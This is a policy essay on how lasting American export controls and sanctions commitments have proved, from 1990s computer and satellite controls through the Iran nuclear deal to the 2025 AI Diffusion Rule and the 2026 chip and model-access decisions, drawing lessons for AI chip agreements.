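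Congress responded by shortening the wait for new limits from 180 days to 60. The House passed the change by 415 to 8 in May 2000, and it became law in October. Computerworld reported that Clinton had wanted one month. In January 2001, days before leaving office, he raised the Tier 3 licence limit to 85,000 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2001) dropped the advance notices, effective 20 March. Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because no meaningful measure existed, but that the 1997 statute required him to keep them. He advised his successor to seek the statute's repeal.

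George W. Bush raised the licence limit again in 2002, to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. The House rejected repeal of the statute in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207. The statute remained in force even after BIS replaced MTOPS, the measure it was written around, with the weighted teraflop in 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) then found that the president's report on the new limit did not fully meet the 1997 requirements.

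By that stage the law affected few sales. Exporters filed 14 licence applications for computers and related hardware in 2003, down from more than 11,000 in 1993. The requirement survived largely because the executive branch had raised the limits so far that it seldom applied.

### Commercial satellites

Congress gave the president no comparable way to relax the controls on satellites. In the 1990s, American companies launched some of their commercial communications satellites on Chinese rockets. The Commerce Department licensed such exports from late 1996. In 1998 the House set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate allegations that two companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed missile technology to China. The committee found that manufacturers had given China missile design information while helping it analyse failed launches.

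Congress acted before the committee published its findings. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the defence act for fiscal 1999 reclassified commercial satellites as "defense articles" and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. The change took effect on 15 March 1999 and put satellites on the munitions list alongside weapons. Exports of items on that list generally need a State Department licence even when the buyer is an ally, so a law prompted by launches in China also affected sales to Europe and Japan.

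Satellite makers said that the transfer delayed licences and lost them sales, because customers could not be sure when or whether approval would come. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, estimated that foreign customers provided 50 to 60 per cent of revenues in the computer and communications satellite industries. Foreign manufacturers could also avoid the delays by designing products without American parts, and American suppliers would then lose even the sales that officials would have approved. According to the Congressional Research Service, purchasing managers at Daimler Chrysler Aerospace reportedly had instructions to rely less on American components in defence and space products because of delays.

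It is harder to tell how much of the industry's trouble the law caused. The transfer happened shortly before a worldwide slump in telecommunications investment, and European satellite makers were becoming stronger competitors anyway. A smaller American market share after 1999 would fit all three causes. The report about Daimler Chrysler is better evidence than a market total because it gives a buyer's reason for turning away, but it is a second-hand account of one company. A stronger test would compare American companies' sales before and after 1999 with those of foreign rivals in the same markets, separating customers by how quickly the United States licensed sales to them.

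Even a president who accepted the industry's complaints could not return satellites to Commerce Department control, because Congress had put them on the munitions list by statute. In June 2009 the House passed a bill that would have allowed the move if the relevant committees approved, but it did not become law. Congress restored the president's discretion in the defence act for fiscal 2013, which President Obama signed in January 2013. After fourteen years American companies had easier access to customers in allied countries, but the act still barred satellite exports to China, whose conduct had prompted the original law. A rival that accepted limits on its AI in return for a general relaxation of export controls could be left out in the same way.

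### Controls kept by law and controls kept by choice

The restrictions that lasted longest without adjustment were those that only Congress could change.

| Restriction | What kept it in force | Who could end or relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use controls in general, 1994–2018 | Mostly presidents' yearly renewals of the emergency | The president or Congress |
| Licence limits for computers | Executive choice | The president, within days |
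| Limit for advance notice of computer sales | Statute | The president, after a report and 180 days, later 60 |
| China's place in Tier 3 for advance notice | Statute | Congress |
| Satellites on the munitions list | Statute, until the act for fiscal 2013 | Congress |

Statutes may not have been the only cause of the delay, because Congress legislated on the exports that worried it most, and a president might have been slow to relax those anyway. The two computer limits of 1999 make a fairer comparison, since the same administration decided to raise both in the same month for much the same reasons. The limit that the executive could change alone changed more than five months before the other.

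A statute that imposes restrictions is a serious obstacle for a government that wants them lifted, because it can prevent even a willing president from lifting them. The Jackson–Vanik amendment did this to presidents who wanted normal trade with Russia, and the AI OVERWATCH Act might do the same by fixing chip thresholds for at least two years.

Restrictions that depend on executive choice are easier to lift, but the relief is less secure. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to firms that those companies own. It suspended the new rule for a year that November, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. BIS did not have to consult the public or return to Congress. The rule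 will then apply again unless officials act.

### The case for keeping the controls

A control can outlast its original reason and still be useful. The Soviet Union no longer existed when the 1997 statute passed, but India and Pakistan were developing nuclear weapons, which both tested in 1998, and China was improving its missiles. Supporters of the computer controls could also cite sales that the law had stopped.

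GAO examined the first thirteen months of the notice system, from February 1998 to March 1999, and presented its results at a hearing transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). Exporters filed 938 notices. Officials let 828 sales go ahead without a licence, returned 9 notices as incomplete and required licence applications for the other 101. They approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in practice blocked the sales. So the system stopped about 9 per cent of the proposed exports. In nine of the cases that needed a licence, the buyer had already received American computers without one before the law took effect.

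Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, told the committee that one blocked buyer, the Harbin Institute of Technology, made rocket casings for China's long-range missiles, and that another ran reactors in India that produced plutonium. The sales would have earned $348,000 and $250,000 for a manufacturer whose new owner had annual revenue of $31 billion. Milhollin argued that filling in a form and waiting ten days was a trivial burden compared with the risk, and that raising the limit to 6,500 would send at least 100 more computers to weapons sites.

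These figures show that officials found suspicious buyers, not that those buyers went without computers. Milhollin said no foreign company offered comparable machines, but Hoydysh told the same hearing that foreign manufacturers would sell over a million of them in 2000, and named companies in Japan, Germany, Taiwan and France. A buyer could also link ordinary computers together. The Cox committee, which was critical of China, concluded that any country willing to pay could reach about 50,000 MTOPS this way.

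Stephen Bryen, a former head of the Pentagon's technology security agency, took a position between them. He saw no point in controlling desktop computers, since factories all over the world made them. But he thought that large machines with many closely connected processors were still worth controlling, because they could run nuclear and missile calculations that a desktop could not. In his view, MTOPS ratings did not separate the two kinds of machine, so the government was controlling the wrong ones and ignoring the specialised software that made the large machines dangerous.

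Officials also struggled to track computers after they were sold. The 1997 statute required them to check every computer above the limit that went to a Tier 3 country. By November 1998 they had checked 104 of the 390 exported in the previous fiscal year. Almost two thirds of the unchecked computers were in China, which had allowed no on-site checks before June 1998. All 104 completed checks were favourable, though investigators were still looking into the possible diversion of two other computers to a military user.

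Licensing records for the wider system are similarly mixed. In fiscal 2008, while the controls rested on emergency powers, BIS approved 84 per cent of 21,213 applications, denied 1 per cent and returned the rest. Defenders can argue that the controls did little harm to trade while letting officials stop the few dangerous sales. Critics can answer that the figures omit customers who bought elsewhere to avoid the licensing process. Neither argument would reassure a foreign government waiting for a restriction to end, since officials could start refusing applications without changing the rule.

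## The Iran nuclear deal: scheduled relief without ratification

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, usually called the Iran nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to lift sanctions in stages over ten years. American controls on computers and satellites included no such schedule. President Obama made the American promises without asking Congress to approve them. President Trump abandoned them in May 2018, more than five years before the next American step was due.

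### The timetable

EEAS's *Annex V*, the implementation plan on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, ties each side's obligations to four dates.

| Date | Iran | United States | EU and UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Prepare its nuclear cuts and agree to wider inspections | Issue sanctions waivers that take effect on Implementation Day | EU: pass a regulation ending its nuclear-related economic sanctions from Implementation Day |
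| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Complete the first cuts, with inspectors' confirmation | Stop applying the listed sanctions and revoke several executive orders | EU: end those sanctions. UN: end seven earlier resolutions but keep specific restrictions |
| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 | Seek ratification of the wider inspections | Seek legislation to end the statutory sanctions and take more names off the blacklist | EU: end its proliferation sanctions. UN: missile restrictions lapse |
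| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | No new step | No new step | EU: end whatever remains. UN: close the Iranian nuclear file |

Transition Day would have come sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitored the deal, had concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Iran's own limits were to last longer. The deal's main text, in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium. These periods began on Implementation Day, so the fifteen-year limits would have lasted until January 2031.

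A state that capped its AI development in return for chips in five years would get no benefit until then. Iran got much of its relief within six months, but that relief was temporary in American law. Obama waived the statutory sanctions without repealing them, so the sanctions would return if a later president did not renew the waivers every few months.

Permanent relief depended on Transition Day, when the United States would "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate" to end the statutory sanctions. This was a promise to try, so a president who sent Congress a bill that failed would have kept it. Iran's government similarly promised to seek its parliament's ratification of the wider inspections, whereas the EU promised outright to end its sanctions.

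The drafters were equally careful to have only the "U.S. Administration" undertake not to reimpose sanctions, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". Senior government officials on all sides were to support the deal in their public statements, but a footnote defined the American officials as members of the administration, which left Congress free to attack the deal.

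### Why Obama did not seek a treaty

At a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing on 28 July 2015, a member asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the administration had not submitted the deal as a treaty. Kerry answered, "because you can't pass a treaty anymore". Groves (2015), who reports the exchange in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate*, thought this a poor reason for avoiding the Senate.

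The administration did not call the deal an executive agreement either. In a letter to Congress that November, which Lawfare quotes, the State Department described it as a set of "political commitments" that nobody had signed. Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) took the letter as proof against the law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, who had argued that the deal had a firmer legal status. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) also noted that the Obama administration treated the deal as not legally binding. The deal had no notice period for leaving.

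Congress had meanwhile given itself a role through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed in May 2015. The act required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran, whatever its legal form. Congress then had 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 if it arrived during the summer, as this one did, and the president could not waive statutory sanctions during the review. If Congress passed a resolution of disapproval, the agreement would still formally exist, but the president could not give the sanctions relief it promised. If Congress did nothing, the relief could go ahead.

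A treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, but the deal needed only 34 senators, because the president could veto a resolution of disapproval and 34 votes would block an override. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a disapproval measure and 42 voted against, leaving the motion two votes short of the 60 it needed. The House rejected a resolution of approval by 269 votes to 162. The deal took effect even though majorities in both chambers opposed it.

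In March 2015, while the talks were still going on, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen", and that later Congresses could change its terms (the text is on the website of Senator Tom Cotton's office). They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain, "perhaps decades". According to USIP, the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that the senators were undermining the credibility of thousands of similar American agreements with other governments.

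Iran accepted the deal four months later and seems to have relied less on American politics than on its own ability to retaliate. The deal records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying, and it let Iran store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying them. In the terms used earlier, Iran could expect the audience cost *A* to be small and hoped the other losses *L* would be large enough.

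### The withdrawal in 2018

Trump had called the deal a disaster throughout the 2016 campaign. In office, he twice certified Iran's compliance, as the review act required every 90 days, but in October 2017 he refused. His refusal gave the Republican Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions through a fast-track procedure, which it did not use. On 8 May 2018, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. All the American sanctions were back by early November.

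Most Americans opposed withdrawing from the deal, by 63 per cent to 29 per cent in a CNN poll from the first week of May. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to favour leaving. In a Pew survey a few days earlier, 40 per cent disapproved of the agreement and 32 per cent approved, so some people who disliked it apparently still thought the country should stay in. After the withdrawal, about two thirds told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that the United States should take part.

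Trump's approval ratings showed little sign that voters punished him for overruling them. Gallup's weekly measure stayed in the low forties before and after the announcement. A small loss might not show up in such a measure, especially as North Korea released three American prisoners the same week and Trump announced a summit with its leader. Republicans lost the House that November, but health care was a far more prominent issue than Iran. Joe Biden won in 2020 after promising to rejoin the deal, but the pandemic dominated that election, and Trump won again in 2024.

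This is weak evidence about audience costs in the strict sense, because Trump had not made the promise. He had publicly committed to leaving the deal, or at least replacing it, so staying in would have exposed him to accusations of inconsistency, and his supporters were the voters most likely to care. Domestic politics can reward a successor in this position for breaking the country's promise. Obama might have suffered for breaking it, but he was no longer in office to be punished.

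Few American companies had reason to defend the deal, because Washington mainly lifted sanctions aimed at foreign firms that traded with Iran and kept most of its ban on American trade. Aircraft sales were an exception. Boeing had agreed to sell Iran Air 80 airliners, at a list price of more than $16 billion, and needed government licences to deliver them. When the Treasury said it would revoke the licences, Boeing said it would follow American policy.

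### Iran's breaches and its demand for a guarantee

For a year Iran kept to its nuclear limits while European governments looked for ways to preserve its trade. They had little success because large European companies would not risk losing access to the American market. Iran then began to break the limits in steps. In July 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit, and in November it restarted enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where it had agreed not to enrich uranium for fifteen years.

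In December 2020 Iran's parliament also passed a law that required enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to the wider inspections unless sanctions relief arrived. By April 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent, not far from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Iran described these steps as the response it had reserved the right to make, while Washington and the European governments called them a breach.

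So Iran did retaliate, but slowly. The most serious retaliation came after Trump left office, so the next president had to deal with most of *L*.

When talks on reviving the deal began in 2021, Iran demanded a guarantee that the United States would not leave again. Mr. Sanctions' *Asking Claude’s Opinion* (2026), a sanctions specialist's summary of an answer by the AI model Claude, reports that the Biden administration said it could not constitutionally give one. Iran's foreign minister then asked Congress directly for a commitment. But in March 2022, 49 of the 50 Republican senators said they would not support the deal then under discussion, a near repeat of the 2015 letter.

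Biden was right that no president can stop a successor from changing policy, but his answer left out that a president can ask Congress to put relief into statute. He did not have the votes for that. The talks had stalled by the autumn of 2022. Besides the guarantee, the obstacles included an IAEA investigation of undeclared nuclear material and Iran's demand that Washington take the Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organisations.

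### What happened when the dates arrived

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) gave legal form to the international part of the schedule. It provided for its own termination ten years after Adoption Day, and some of its restrictions were due to end earlier, including an arms embargo that would lapse after five years. In August 2020 the Trump administration asked the Council to extend the embargo, but only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. The administration then tried to restore all the old UN sanctions. Most of the Council's members replied that the United States had given up the right to do so by leaving the deal. The embargo lapsed on schedule on 18 October 2020.

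Transition Day three years later allows a closer comparison, because several promises fell due at once. The only one that took effect was the end of the UN missile restrictions, which needed no further decision. The EU had to act to lift its own sanctions and decided to keep them, as did Britain, and both cited Iran's breaches since 2019. The United States had left the deal and did not seek the legislation, and Iran had not ratified the wider inspections.

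This contrast has limits, because the Europeans had a serious complaint about Iran's conduct and might well have extended the UN restrictions too if they could. But that would have taken a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto, so the automatic end date protected Iran. A promise to end American chip controls would have similar protection only if some American institution could block an extension.

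The deal also included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring sanctions on Iran. Any participant that accused Iran of serious non-compliance could notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because Britain, France or the United States could end the relief by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

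Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the UN sanctions returned a month later, three weeks before Termination Day would have abolished the procedure. The approaching end date probably encouraged them to act then, since they would soon lose their last means of restoring the sanctions. Negotiators who put a snapback clause in an AI agreement should expect the same rush to use it just before it expires.

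Russia and China denied that the procedure was valid, and the dispute has continued since the deal ended. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) describes a deeply divided Security Council as an obstacle to any relief for Iran from the restored sanctions.

### A second promise in 2026

The war that began in February 2026 led to another American promise without ratification. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum with Iran to end the fighting. In Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding*, the United States "undertakes to terminate all types of sanctions", and the version in PBS's *What's in the agreement to end the U.S. war in Iran* adds that it would do so on a schedule set in a final deal. The two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the final deal, which a binding Security Council resolution would have to adopt, according to The Week's *‘End of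 war’* (2026).

The 2015 review act has no expiry date, so it still applied. The White House gave Congress the text on 18 June, as The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026) reported. Four days later the Treasury issued a licence that paused sanctions on Iranian oil. FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026) argues that the licence appeared to break the act's 30-day ban on relief. Vice President JD Vance said officials were confident that they could lift the sanctions temporarily without going to Congress. According to Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil*, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School thought that officials probably lacked the authority but that a lawsuit would likely fail because few people would have standing to sue.

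So a statute restricting relief did not stop a president who wanted to give it, at least for a while. The case also comes closer to a test of personal consistency than the 2018 withdrawal. Kaczynski and Hansler (2026), in *Trump’s Iran agreement embraces sanctions relief*, point out that Trump, Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were backing a policy they had condemned for years. Rubio had signed the 2015 letter. Senators from both parties objected, but they demanded a chance to review the agreement, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026).

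Iran gained little that lasted. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final agreement, according to Legis1, and the Treasury secretary announced new economic measures against Iran.

### Whether ratification would have saved the deal

The best argument for ratification is that it would have required the support of 67 senators, many of them Republicans, which would have made the deal harder for a Republican candidate to run against. A treaty would also probably have required notice before withdrawal, perhaps a year, during which Iran, European governments and Congress could have tried to change the president's mind. If Congress had also repealed the sanctions statutes, a later president could not have restored the sanctions just by letting waivers lapse.

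Mr. Sanctions reports a similar design, in which Congress would approve permanent relief by majority vote, write it into statute and limit the president's power to withdraw, as it has done for NATO. The president would keep the power to issue temporary waivers, because negotiators need concessions they can make quickly and reverse. Requiring only a majority would prevent a third of the Senate from blocking a deal, but the 2015 deal could not have won a majority either.

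Obama's realistic alternatives to an unratified deal were therefore no deal, or one with terms hard enough on Iran to win over about 25 more senators, which Iran might have refused. The unratified deal still gave Iran more than two years of sanctions relief and the United States more than three years of verified limits on Iran's nuclear program.

The Trump administration also withdrew from a treaty with Iran that had been ratified with the Senate's consent, a 1955 treaty of amity that protected trade between the two countries. Iran had relied on it to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice over the renewed sanctions. On 3 October 2018 the court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety parts. The same day, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States was ending the treaty. A ratified nuclear deal would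 have had more supporters than a half-forgotten treaty from the 1950s, but Trump had the power to leave treaties and had campaigned on leaving the nuclear deal, so he could still have given notice in 2017.

Repealing the sanctions statutes would have been a stronger safeguard, but a complete one would have required Congress to restrict the president's emergency powers too. Those powers, which kept export controls in force after their statute expired, also authorize sanctions, and in August 2018 Trump used them to restore measures that Obama had revoked.

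Even if Trump had stayed in the deal, the legislation due in October 2023 would probably have failed in Congress. In December 2016, while Iran was complying, the Senate voted 99 to 0 to extend the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 for ten years rather than let it expire. Jewish Insider's *Senate rolls Iran sanctions extension into Russia sanctions bill* (2026) reported that senators added a further five-year extension to a sanctions bill in July 2026. Iran could not have called the failure of the 2023 legislation a breach, because the United States had promised only to seek it.

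## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule set how many American AI chips most countries could buy over three years and how a country could qualify for more. It rested only on the agency's power to write export regulations. Congress, which had a chance to review President Obama's promises to Iran, never voted on the rule. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before companies had to comply.

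### Three groups of countries

Exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. The new rule extended this requirement to the whole world, and exporters' chances of getting a licence depended on the destination and on where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. BIS (2025) listed 18 favoured allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those countries or the United States could import chips into the 18 countries without applying for a licence, once they had certified that they would not pass the chips on. Officials would presume against approving any sale to countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran. The law firm Perkins Coie counts 22 such countries, plus Macau.

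The remaining countries, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Poland and Switzerland, formed a middle group. The rule capped the total computing power each of these countries could buy, whereas the computer tiers of 1996 had limited the power of each machine.

The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for the years 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The cap therefore allowed a country roughly 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. Officials would presume in favour of applications until a country reached its cap and would then follow a policy of denial. Chips that had arrived before 2025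 did not count towards the cap.

### What Brazil could have bought

A Brazilian university or hospital could have ordered up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these orders would not have counted towards Brazil's cap of 50,000. Larger buyers with no special status would have shared that cap.

The Brazilian government could have doubled the cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. The White House (2025) said such agreements would align a country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

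Companies could also apply to become "validated end users" with limits of their own. A Brazilian data-centre company that met American security standards could have held the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in Brazil in early 2025, and 320,000 in 2027. An American cloud company could have placed up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in Brazil and up to 25 per cent in all countries outside the favoured group combined, but would have had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips sent to validated companies would not have counted towards a country's cap.

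The table adds up these limits, in H100s, for a hypothetical case in which an American cloud company with a million chips and a Brazilian company both want to build as much as they can.

| Limit in Brazil by 2027 | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| American cloud company | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Brazilian validated company | 0 | 320,000 |
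| Total | 120,000 | 490,000 |

The figure of zero assumes that a Brazilian company could not qualify until its government had reached an agreement. One passage of the rule requires such an agreement, but another provides only that Washington "may" seek assurances first. If the stricter passage applied, the agreement would have gained Brazil up to 370,000 chips.

That reward for adopting American policies was large but not secure. BIS wanted its "three-year roadmap" to make planning easier for industry, yet it declined to set caps beyond 2027 because security needs, world politics and the AI industry were all changing. Licences for these chips would generally last one year instead of the usual four. The White House described the status of validated companies from allied countries as "enduring", but BIS could revoke it if they broke the conditions. If the United States or a partner government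 ended their agreement, BIS could also withdraw the status of validated companies in the partner country. The rule's list of countries that had earned a higher cap was blank when BIS published it.

### The control on model weights

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that are needed to run it. According to the law firm Steptoe, these would have been the first export controls on weights. They applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and officials would by default refuse licences for users based outside the United States and the 18 allies. A middle-group country could get more chips through an agreement with Washington, but the default for weights would stay the same.

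The threshold could rise over time because BIS exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best model whose weights were public. If matching that model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could freely export the weights of a private model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Companies could also continue to let foreign customers use powerful models over the internet without handing over the weights.

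### Withdrawal by press release

BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. In the preamble, BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, so that they had time to study it and respond.

On 13 May, the new administration announced it was rescinding the rule. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised to publish a formal repeal and, at some later date, a replacement.

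The press release did not change the regulations, which, as the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out, would stay as they were until BIS published a repeal. Exporters who shipped chips without the new licences were therefore relying on an instruction that Kessler or a successor could withdraw.

The delay also caused confusion about sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. An older control covered these sales, but the Diffusion Rule appears to have limited it to less powerful chips, because the rule's worldwide licence requirement would cover the most powerful ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, it was unclear which control, if any, still covered sales of the most powerful chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that these sales needed a licence. Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

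BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the agency had never enforced the rule. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two surviving parts. One is an exception that lets companies ship chips abroad for manufacturing or storage before the final sale. The other extends American controls to chips made abroad with American technology, regardless of destination.

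The same document introduced new controls, so it partly serves as the promised replacement. But the changes BIS lists include no national caps and no standard way for a government to earn better access. The administration has instead promoted sales through its AI Exports Program. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge officials to use the programme for economic statecraft, not merely to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

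### Why the rule was easy to drop

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the permanent law that followed decades of lapses and emergency orders, gives the executive branch broad power to decide which exports need a licence. In the act, Congress asked for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also flexible enough to adapt, and left officials to balance the two aims.

When most federal agencies repeal a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires them to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain their decision, and a court can overturn the repeal if it is arbitrary. In 2020, the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending DACA, which protected some young immigrants from deportation, partly because officials had not considered how much people relied on it. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from most of these requirements,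 including court review for arbitrariness. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but it would probably lose if its only complaint was that it had relied on the old rule.

A lawsuit was unlikely in any case. Courts seldom review a decision not to enforce a rule, and American industry had protested against this one. A foreign government that had hoped for a higher cap had no obvious right to sue.

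The rule was also a weak signal in Martin's terms because it was easy to make. An outgoing administration issued it without a vote in Congress or a completed comment period. As with the Iran deal, a predecessor had made the promise, so the new administration faced almost no audience cost for dropping it.

### Two decisions in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it had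 not received detailed written support for the government's position.

The department made this change by letter, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The order went further than the Diffusion Rule, which had restricted the export of weights but let foreign customers use the models online. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, and that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Foreign customers had lost access overnight less than three weeks earlier.

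The November rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule was mainly a new restriction. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in data centres elsewhere. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

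BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would divert the chips. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The rule took effect on the day of publication, with comments due two months later. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Others in Washington might therefore be able to override an understanding that a foreign government had negotiated with Commerce officials. Tightening the controls also won praise at home from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce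 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### Speed against lasting commitments

The best argument for giving officials this freedom is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates. BIS justified the November rule by citing rapid advances in cloud computing, which let people use American chips without importing them. A statute that controlled only shipments would have missed this. Officials can also correct their mistakes quickly. They lifted the order against Anthropic after 18 days, whereas in 1999 a statute kept an outdated limit on personal computers in force for months after the president decided to raise it. Broad powers would also let officials stop a promised release of chips at once if it turned out to be dangerous, while a strict statute might force them to wait for Congress.

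A rule can allow some flexibility with less discretion than this. The Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights would have risen as public models improved, without BIS having to issue a new rule each time. Negotiators could similarly tie the release of chips to a published measure of progress.

When access is left to officials' discretion, a promise of access lasts only as long as the officials in power want to keep it. A later administration can drop the promise without breaking any law or waiting for new evidence. BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule before it had been tried, so the withdrawal had more to do with a change of president than with a change in technology.

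Discretion can also leave other countries unsure what the current policy is. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises Trump's executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. By mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. Even companies that had wanted light regulation found the uncertainty difficult. In June, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that some in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style rules.

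Congress could limit this discretion by writing thresholds into law, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would, but the satellite controls showed that such limits can be hard to lift.

### Who had relied on the rule

Dropping the Diffusion Rule probably did little harm to middle-group countries. Only four months passed between its publication and the press release, and companies had not yet had to comply. To become validated end users, they would have had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, vet their staff and meet strict American security standards, some of them not due until January 2026. A few may have started early. The Emirati AI company G42 began removing Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, but the rule did not exist yet.

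Many of these countries had also disliked the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that American partners and allies had joined the protests against it, so its withdrawal relieved some of the governments it had placed in the middle group. The United Arab Emirates did well without it. Two days after the press release, during a visit by Trump, the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The rescission shows how easily a new administration can drop a commitment made by regulation, but it reveals little about how foreign governments react when they lose something they wanted.

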